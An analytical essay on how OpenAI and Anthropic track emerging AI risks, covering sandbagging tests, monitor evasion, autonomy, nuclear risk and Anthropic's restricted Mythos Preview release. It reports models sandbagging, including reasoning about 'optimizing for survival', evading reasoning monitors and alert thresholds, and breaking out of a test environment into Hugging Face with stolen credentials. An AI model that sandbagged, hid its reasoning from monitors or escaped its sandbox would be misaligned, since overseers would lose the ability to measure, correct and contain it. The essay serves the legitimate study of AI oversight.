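Outside groups did much of the early testing. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), its first under the new framework, included work by METR on autonomy and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo then tested GPT-5, as described in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and supplied the sandbagging results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured how well a model could control its own written reasoning, which matters because the company's monitors read that reasoning. OpenAI ran many more tests of its own for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

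| Model and date | Research Category | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Long-range autonomy | METR estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time | About 1.5 hours for o3 and 1.25 hours for o4-mini |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Sandbagging | METR read o3's outputs; Apollo gave both models goals in invented scenarios | METR noticed no deliberate sandbagging but could have missed it; Apollo found some |
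| o3, April 2025 | Undermining safeguards | Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI system | The model was able to do so |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Sandbagging | Apollo used similar scenarios | The model sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Long-range autonomy | OpenAI used proxy tests and expert judgement | OpenAI concluded that the model lacked it |
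| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Sandbagging | Apollo tested for strategic deception | Occasional sandbagging, including on biology and chemistry questions |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Undermining safeguards | Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI system | 0.88 out of 1, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Undermining safeguards | OpenAI told the model to change the style or content of its reasoning | It succeeded in 0.3% of passages of 10,000 characters |
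| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Long-range autonomy | OpenAI set long hacking tasks as part of its cyber evaluation | A working attack on a browser after 41 hours without expert guidance |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Sandbagging | OpenAI told the model to underperform and hide it | A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases on one test and none on another |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Undermining safeguards | OpenAI told the model to carry out sabotage unnoticed | Sensitive monitors that saw its reasoning and actions caught nearly every case |

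OpenAI put the heading "Research Category Update" above Apollo's results for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not above its own much larger set of results for Astra, so some of the matches in the table are inferences. The lack of labels also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise to share findings on each category.

The tests have become more realistic, as one would expect from the argument for preparing early. Apollo's 2025 scenarios were short and invented. By September 2026, OpenAI was recreating parts of its own computer systems to test whether a model could sabotage them unnoticed. But OpenAI's list probably did not start this work, because Apollo's o3 results include a comparison with o1, which OpenAI released before the list existed.

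### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed protection against misalignment even without long-range autonomy. OpenAI said in a note in the system card that the model did not, so it clarified the rule in the same document where it relied on that clarification.

OpenAI's reading made the decision depend on long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this capability and had instead used proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks on a command line. OpenAI said that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed the conclusion, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

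Some other evidence in the card suggested the opposite. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

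There was also good evidence for OpenAI's view. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, asked GPT-5.3-Codex to carry out a set of realistic attacks with many stages, and it completed none of them. OpenAI had also been monitoring its employees' use of the model for coding and had seen little sign of misalignment. Together, these results suggest that the model was becoming more autonomous but still struggled with complicated operations.

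The bigger problem is that OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each capability. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For long-range autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had the capability. With only proxy tests, it would have had trouble ruling that capability out. The difference is a direct effect of leaving autonomy on the list, because OpenAI had written a cautious rule for cybersecurity, which it tracked, but none for autonomy.

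The difference mattered because OpenAI was not ready to provide the protections. Its monitoring checked the model's actions only after they happened, and OpenAI wrote that this was not good enough for a safeguards report on the risks of internal use. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to build better protections, restrict its own use of the model, or violate its framework.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the framework seemed unambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. OpenAI promised to speed up its monitoring work and to get better at measuring long-range autonomy, and it kept the first promise more clearly than the second.

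### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges OpenAI uses to measure cyber capability. According to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then used stolen credentials, among other things, to get in.

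The attack by OpenAI's models on another company comes very close to OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy, a cyberattack with no human directing it. It happened five months after OpenAI said in February that it was still working out how to measure the capability. That is strong evidence against relying on research alone to be ready in time. A rough threshold in early 2025 would have given OpenAI a reason to ask how much each new model could do on its own, though it might not have prevented the attack.

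State attorneys general blamed a more basic mistake. They wrote in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Better network security could have stopped the models however autonomous they were. OpenAI also believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to this test.

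The gap was in OpenAI's internal use of its models, which was also the subject of the February dispute. If OpenAI had accepted the Midas Project's reading, it would have had to write a safeguards report on internal use several months before the incident. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented the incident, since the report might have covered employees' use of coding models and left out test runs. But the SAG would have had to judge whether internal monitoring was good enough, and OpenAI had already admitted that it was not.

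The incident is weaker evidence about intermediate lists in general, because developers without OpenAI's list had the same kind of failure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Neither company had long-range autonomy on an intermediate list. The Next Web also reported that the incident fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and in August called for a stronger California law. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who said this could also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

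### Where Astra's safeguards came from

OpenAI kept some training on hold for longer than the two-week pause that followed the incident. It restarted a large training run on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released Astra two days later.

| Safeguard | What appears to have led to it |
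|---|---|
| Training Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, monitoring users for misuse, and limiting access to advanced cyber features | The Tracked Category for cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced such measures when GPT-5.3-Codex reached High and strengthened them for Astra. |
| The two-week pause and stronger isolation of research networks | The Hugging Face incident. |
| Encrypting copies of Astra, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it | The finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, soon after the incident. |
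| Monitoring all of Astra's internal work with tools | Earlier research on deception, which OpenAI expanded after the incident and the Critical finding. |
| Monitoring customers' use of Astra for misaligned actions | The internal system, which OpenAI extended because a misaligned model with Critical cyber skills could do severe harm. |

OpenAI does not credit the Research Categories with any of these safeguards. The clearest link is that a capability on the list counted towards a requirement. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI had said the rule should work this way when it defended GPT-5.3-Codex.

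It probably made little difference to the result. OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development for any model that is Critical in cybersecurity, however autonomous it is. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have used a dedicated test to conclude that Astra could act autonomously. The best evidence came from its cyber evaluation. In one task, experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours and adapted it to the browser's official release in another 12. Astra also solved nine out of ten of Irregular's realistic multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

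OpenAI's monitoring of internal work is better evidence that research on a listed risk can lead to safeguards before the risk is promoted. OpenAI began this in about September 2025, months before any of its models reached High in cybersecurity. The monitoring grew out of research on reading GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deception, and deceiving people is part of OpenAI's definition of undermining safeguards. OpenAI already had a system to build on when it needed to monitor Astra.

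However, that early system had large gaps. It covered employees' coding work but not the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI extended it to all work with tools only after the attack, accepting a computing overhead of roughly 20%. The new system can also alert staff who can stop a model's work. The method came from research on deception, but OpenAI had a reason to accept the overhead of using it everywhere because of the attack and the cyber threshold.

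### Whether OpenAI allowed for sandbagging

OpenAI measured how well Astra could sandbag without getting caught. It told Astra to answer some questions wrongly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by the same amount. A monitor then read the models' reasoning for signs of deliberate failure.

When OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, the monitor still caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. On a set of software engineering tasks, it never caught Astra. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which sees actions as well as reasoning, caught Astra in 2.1% of those tasks. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

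OpenAI did not then apply the cautious upper bound that its framework lists as one response to sandbagging. It did use an upper bound in its biology tests, but only for Astra's refusals, which it counted as correct answers. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. Sandbagging is harder to spot than a refusal because the model gives a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

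A rough calculation shows why the missing adjustment could matter. Astra's score fell by about 16 percentage points when OpenAI told it to sandbag on the dangerous knowledge test. In OpenAI's evaluation of AI self-improvement, Astra fixed 78% of a set of real research bugs, which OpenAI said was below its indicative threshold for High. If sandbagging had also lowered this score by 16 points, Astra's true score would have been 94%. OpenAI does not give the threshold, so it is unclear whether 94% would have reached it. The two tests are also very different, and OpenAI used several others to judge self-improvement. A cautious upper bound is meant to account for this kind of uncertainty, but OpenAI did not publish one.

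OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Its definition of sandbagging requires a model to have the tendency as well as the ability, and Astra sandbagged in these tests because OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading Astra's reasoning but did not ask it to evade the monitor, Astra did not hide its sandbagging. If OpenAI treated every model that could fail on instruction as dangerous, it would have to treat every strong model that way.

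This defence is weak because OpenAI responds only after it finds sandbagging, which it can no longer do reliably. Its own results suggest that it would probably miss sandbagging by a model that tries to hide it. A better rule would apply once monitors can no longer rule sandbagging out. OpenAI could then add a margin to the scores of any model that its monitors fail to catch in tests like these, and base the margin on how much ability the model can hide.

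Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes sandbagged on biology or chemistry questions without a goal that called for it, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. A higher biology score would not have moved the model to High, because OpenAI was already treating it as High. The same was true of GPT-5, which OpenAI had chosen to treat as High in biology when Apollo found it sandbagging. But OpenAI ruled out High capability in self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, partly on a test where it did slightly worse than an older model. The drop may well have been chance, but OpenAI reported no adjustment for sandbagging there either.

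### Astra's ability to evade monitors

OpenAI measured undermining safeguards in more detail than any other Research Category, and it was open about an unfavorable result. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the public, OpenAI wrote that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. This is mainly because Astra writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

| Measure | Astra | Earlier model |
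|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI's test, passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or word pieces) | 60.9% | 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol; 1.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| Follows similar instructions (UK AI Security Institute) | 93% | 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol |
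| Shows awareness of being in a test during simulated coding work (OpenAI) | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Shows awareness of being in a test, at the second-highest reasoning setting (Apollo) | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned that the maths result may be too high because some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor. OpenAI did, and found that Astra's ability to do so depends mostly on what information the monitor has access to.

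In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, though OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning remain easier to monitor.

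Even monitors with full visibility can fail in practice. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks in a copy of its own systems, along with secret instructions to carry out sabotage. A sensitive monitor caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's usual system ranks alerts by urgency to determine when to call its security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest level. OpenAI expects to improve this, but a monitor that flags sabotage without marking it as urgent may not stop it in time.

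This work fits the argument that enabling capabilities should be conditions on other risks, because OpenAI tested its monitors against a model that was trying to beat them. For Astra, it also uses the fuller kind of monitor, which reads both reasoning and actions. Neither step required a separate threshold for undermining safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra mainly because the model seemed less inclined to misbehave. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misalignment 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI also placed a forbidden target beside very hard hacking tasks to test whether a model would repeat the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In one scenario, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%.

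These are large improvements, but Astra's awareness of tests makes them hard to interpret. Apollo said the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had. OpenAI tried to correct for this awareness by excluding coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That helps, but a model that writes down less of its reasoning could recognise a test without mentioning it.

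Astra had a perfect record on OpenAI's own test but did worse on a similar one from the UK institute. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access more clearly. It often suspected that the environment was a simulation, so it might behave better with real targets.

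OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. This commitment is close to a threshold for one of its Research Categories, but it would be much more useful if OpenAI had stated the limit. OpenAI already has the measurements it needs to set one, such as the share of sabotage that its monitors catch, so a lack of tests is no longer a good reason to omit it.

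### Replication and who does the research

OpenAI has published much less about autonomous replication. Some of its sabotage tests for Astra covered parts of this skill, such as moving protected model weights or starting a copy of a model outside the monitoring system, but OpenAI reported these as tests of evading monitors. Neither the GPT-5.3-Codex card nor the Astra card includes a test of whether a model could pay for its own computers, keep copies running and resist shutdown, although OpenAI had sketched similar tests in 2023.

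The most relevant outside work is METR's assessment of GPT-5, which included rogue replication among its three threat models. METR noted that, unlike its other published reports, this one needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. OpenAI therefore had control over what the public learned from one of the few outside assessments of this risk, though this does not mean that it changed the findings.

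The difference between categories matters to the dispute over whether OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which the company denies. The Astra card shows that OpenAI is still doing serious research on sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but most of it appears in the sections on alignment and monitoring rather than the one on preparedness. OpenAI can therefore study these risks well even if few people on the preparedness team work on them.

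Replication fits less easily into alignment research, because a model could be able to replicate without any tendency to do so. Someone has to work out which steps are hardest and build tests for them, which is the kind of work the preparedness team was set up to do. OpenAI has not said who is doing this work, or who would turn the results on sandbagging and monitoring into thresholds. The researchers who produced those results may not be responsible for setting thresholds.

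Outside testers cannot easily fill the gap. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. The UK institute ran out of time to test how well monitors work when Astra carries out long tasks with tools. METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini in 2025 but still said that testing a finished model could offer only limited assurance. It suggested also testing models during development, which OpenAI would have to arrange.

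## Nuclear risk at OpenAI and cyber operations at Anthropic

Governments keep much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, so OpenAI cannot study them with just its own staff and models, as it can sandbagging and sabotage. Anthropic's researchers could study cyber operations, the only risk on its list, by asking a model to break into software. Neither company promoted either risk to full tracking, but both put safeguards in place, so the two cases help show how much protection depends on promotion.

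### OpenAI's reasons for demoting nuclear risk

OpenAI explained the demotion in its 2025 framework. The basics of nuclear weapon design are public, but building one also requires a great deal of classified information and expertise. Physical barriers include obtaining fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and specialised equipment. Because of the resources involved and the legal controls on information and equipment, OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

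Secrecy makes nuclear risk harder to measure, and being measurable is one of the five criteria for a Tracked Category. If OpenAI does not know which steps slow a weapons programme, it cannot test whether a model helps with them. But the criterion allows OpenAI to "construct or adopt" its tests. A government laboratory could write the questions, run them in a secure room and report only whether the model had passed a threshold, so OpenAI would not need to see the secrets. Secrecy therefore explains why OpenAI cannot measure the risk alone, but it is a weaker reason for not tracking the risk at all.

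The physical barriers make a nuclear attack less likely, but OpenAI has no criterion for likelihood and requires only a plausible pathway from the capability to severe harm. A government that has the material and equipment but lacks expertise probably has such a pathway, though a terrorist group with no uranium may not. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a threshold for roughly that government's case, covering models that could substantially help moderately resourced states' weapons programmes. OpenAI does track biological weapons, which also require materials and equipment, though these are much easier to get.

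Neither reason fits radiological weapons well. The best-known kind, a dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and needs no fissile material or secret design. OpenAI calls these risks "related but distinct" and says its nuclear work informs its work on them, but it gives no separate reason for demoting them. It also doesn't score either weapon against its criteria, so the judgements in this table are inferences.

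| Criterion | Nuclear weapon | Radiological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Doubtful for a small group, stronger for a state | Yes |
| Measurable | Only partly, without classified information | Mostly, though details of how sites protect their material are sensitive |
| Severe | Yes | Doubtful, because deaths would probably be few, though economic damage could be very large |
| Net new | Yes, if a model let a small group do what only states have done | Doubtful, because a simple device requires little expertise |
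| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably, because contamination starts at once |

On this reading, OpenAI does not fully track nuclear risk because it cannot measure it, and does not fully track radiological risk because the harm is probably too small or too easy to cause without AI. OpenAI nearly says this when it writes that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe and that it will research them first. Access to classified testing could therefore lead OpenAI to fully track nuclear risk, but would do little to change how it treats radiological risk. Because OpenAI puts both risks in one category, it is hard to tell what would have to change before it fully tracked either.

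### The nine experts who tested o1

OpenAI rated nuclear risk before it stopped fully tracking it. For o1, a 2024 model, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics through a senior member of its national security team. The specialists learned the four risk levels OpenAI then used, from low to critical, and took a 20-question quiz on them. Then they tried to get help with weapons from a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. If a specialist rated a conversation high or critical, OpenAI sent it to other experts for review.

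The experts held 42 conversations and ended up rating 32 low and ten medium. Four had started at high, but the reviewers lowered them. The version of o1 with safety training refused every prompt from the medium and high conversations. OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and harder questions about expert and practical knowledge.

OpenAI concluded that o1, with its safety training, could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It said it could not assess some steps of weapons development because it had used no classified information. OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy, including on how sites secure nuclear and radiological material.

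So OpenAI could apply thresholds to nuclear risk using public knowledge, though only roughly. Experts disagreed by at least one level on about a tenth of the 42 conversations, which is a small sample. This kind of test is also more informative about weak models than strong ones, because a model that fails on public questions is unlikely to help with the secret steps. Once models answer the public questions easily, someone with access to the secrets has to decide whether those models are dangerous. Models have improved so much since 2024 that o1's ratings are no guide to how current models would rate, which makes OpenAI's concern about classified information more serious now than when OpenAI raised it.

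When OpenAI demoted the risk, it said it built safeguards against high-risk questions about making weapons and tested how well its models refused them. It also promised to consult US national security officials on assessing the risk. Nuclear weapons also appear in OpenAI's legal document of May 2026, though not in its upper tiers.

Refusals are a real safeguard against nuclear misuse, and OpenAI could provide them without fully tracking the risk. But a capability test would measure how much help someone could get after bypassing the refusals, which a refusal rate does not. The thresholds for other risks also help protect against nuclear misuse, because someone who cannot steal the weights of a model rated High in biology cannot use them for nuclear work either.

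### How Google and Anthropic treat nuclear risk

Google puts all four kinds of CBRN weapon under one threshold, for models that help people with low to medium resources do severe harm. Such people could make a dirty bomb much more easily than a nuclear weapon. A dirty bomb that would not do severe harm could still fall under Google's lower threshold, for attacks that cause significant harm. Google's thresholds can therefore cover dirty bombs, which OpenAI's criteria probably exclude.

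A single threshold for several kinds of weapons can hide neglect of one of them. Google defines its threshold by a set of reference scenarios but does not say which weapons they involve. If all the scenarios involved biological weapons, a model could pose a nuclear danger without reaching the threshold.

Anthropic worked around the secrecy by partnering with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The partnership began in April 2024. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's team.

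Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96% accurate in testing. The test used invented prompts, partly to protect users' privacy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reported that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The NNSA checked that the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic improved the classifier based on the agency's comments.

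Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying, because the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of worrying prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Such conversations are rare in real use.

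The lack of false alarms is therefore less impressive than it sounds. In a set of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80. Even a tenth of that false alarm rate would create a lot of work for a company with millions of users.

Anthropic did find false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. Some were about news from the Middle East, and a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's announcement gives no accuracy figure for real use.

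The partnership weakens OpenAI's argument from secrecy. Government experts tested Anthropic's models for a year, then gave the company something it could use without revealing their secrets. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers. However, the classifier can only detect worrying conversations, not measure how much a model could help with a weapon. Anthropic's announcement does not include the NNSA's test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results would satisfy OpenAI's criterion.

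Anthropic fully tracked nuclear and radiological weapons when it built the classifier, because its thresholds covered all CBRN weapons. The weapons thresholds in its April 2026 policy and in the current version, 3.4, cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not list this change in the changelog. The closest remaining threshold is for AI systems that greatly speed up research in important fields, including weapons development, but Anthropic says that for now it will focus its evaluations on AI research.

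OpenAI explained why it demoted nuclear risk, and it kept the risk on a public list. Anthropic did more practical work on the risk, then left it out of its thresholds without giving a reason in the changelog. No threshold in Anthropic's current policy requires the company to keep its nuclear classifier running.

### Cyber operations before and after Anthropic's rewrite

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined the cyber capability on its list as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples included writing complex malware and finding new chains of zero-day exploits, which use flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic thought this capability might require the stronger safeguards it used for weapons risks. In the meantime, it would consider giving some users more access than others or releasing advanced models in phases.

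Anthropic dropped its cyber operations entry in February 2026 without replacing it with a threshold. Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published the same month, reported that every member had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The paper also acknowledged that cyber risk thresholds are hard to set and test.

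Anthropic still covers cyber operations in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on how it will comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic says the framework has tiers for assessing cyber offence as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (December 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains Anthropic's voluntary statement of best practice, which may go further than the law, but the framework now covers more than the policy does on cyber and nuclear risk.

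Anthropic may have left cyber operations out because it raised the severity threshold for its voluntary policy, though it does not give this as its reason. It now uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Most cyberattacks are far less severe than that, but simultaneous attacks on many hospitals, banks and power grids might not be.

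### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day Anthropic made an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, available to its staff. In the model's system card, Anthropic writes that early signs in training had suggested very strong general capabilities, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. It reports the leap in cyber skills as a finding from its testing and does not say when it first noticed the leap. The list disappeared just as the capability arrived, but the timing does not show that Anthropic dropped the list because of the new model.

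Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Its results were far better than those of earlier models:

- It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, in every one of ten attempts.
- On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6.
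- In a test on the Firefox browser, it made reliable use of four separate flaws to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.
- In an outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done so.

The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic ran the Firefox test without some of the browser's normal defences. The outside testers concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, but their simulations lacked many of the defensive tools real networks have.

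In April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic monitored their use for three kinds of activity: work that is almost never legitimate, such as making computer worms; risky work with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and common defensive work, such as finding flaws. It did not block any of these, because it had vetted the partners and wanted them to be able to do defensive work.

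Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The version of this voluntary policy in force at the time had no threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low, but that assessment did not cover the danger that kept the model from general release.

The old list would not have required the restriction either. Mythos Preview could do much of what the entry described, including finding new zero-day exploits, but the entry only required Anthropic to investigate the capability and consider limiting access. Anthropic did both two months after removing that requirement.

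Anthropic later released a more capable model in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 available for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. This closely resembles the 2025 idea of giving some users more access than others, though Anthropic does not say the list led to this approach.

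### Whether a developer needs a rule to act

Mythos Preview is good evidence that a developer can respond to a serious risk without a threshold or a list. Anthropic tested the model, found a danger and withheld the model from the public. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz approved of this decision and noted that the only earlier model initially withheld from the public entirely was GPT-2, which OpenAI held back out of general caution. Anthropic was responding to a specific danger, which was that attackers could have used Mythos Preview to find flaws in nearly all the world's software.

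Discretion may have worked better than a threshold would have. If Anthropic had set a threshold in 2025 using hacking competitions, the test would have become too easy as its models improved. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative and pays more attention to attacks on real software. Discretion lets a company respond to new evidence without waiting for a policy revision. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if its policy did not require it.

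The same facts also support the critics. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its voluntary policy. Outsiders would have had no threshold to cite, whereas the Midas Project could cite one when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The policy also sets no standard for how good cyber safeguards must be before a model like this can go on general release. Anthropic therefore had to make that judgement itself for Fable 5, and critics could not check it against the policy.

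Holding the model back was also a relatively easy decision. The model had produced working attacks, so the danger was obvious, and Anthropic could still put the model to good use by giving it to defenders. A developer will find it harder to hold a model back if its abilities have grown gradually or if a rival is already selling something similar. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to explain why it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the least careful ones set the pace of development. This competitive pressure applies at least as strongly to a precaution that no policy requires.

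A cyber threshold would not have guaranteed the restriction, since Anthropic does not promise to follow its stronger recommendations. But with a threshold, Anthropic would have to say in every Risk Report whether its models had crossed it, how much risk remained and whether its safeguards met the recommended standard. Anthropic can already include cyber risk in those reports, but its policy requires them to cover only risks that have thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold did more, because it required safeguards during Astra's development as well as at release.

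The case for relying on discretion is weaker still for nuclear risk. Anthropic's researchers could watch Mythos Preview break into a browser and understand what it was doing. But if a model supplied the missing step in a weapon design, OpenAI's staff might think it was just good at physics. OpenAI cannot use its discretion well if it does not recognise the danger, so it would need someone with access to classified information to test its models regularly, whether or not its own staff had seen anything worrying. In its present rules, OpenAI promises consultation but sets no schedule for such tests.

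## How waiting lists with published rules have worked in other fields

OpenAI's list, with five entries after 20 months, is too short and too new to estimate how often a listed risk moves up. Public bodies have kept comparable lists on a larger scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists contaminants it may limit in drinking water, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service lists species waiting for legal protection. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) sorted coronavirus variants into tiers and moved them up and down.

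### Drinking water and the duty to decide

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require EPA to publish a Contaminant Candidate List every five years. The list covers substances that occur or probably occur in public water systems and that have no federal limit but may need one. According to EPA, listing a substance places no requirements on water systems.

Every five years, EPA must also decide whether to regulate at least five of the listed contaminants. EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) sets out three conditions for deciding to regulate: the contaminant may harm health, it occurs (or very probably occurs) often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and the head of EPA judges that regulation would meaningfully reduce the risk. If EPA decides to regulate, it has 24 months to propose a limit and another 18 to make it final,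 with a possible nine-month extension.

In 1986, Congress told EPA to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and at least 25 more every three years. That schedule proved unworkable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)*. A 1996 law replaced it with a deadline for deciding whether to regulate contaminants, which EPA can meet by deciding not to.

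It has nearly always said no. The table leaves out four decisions on related chemicals that EPA made outside the regular rounds in 2024.

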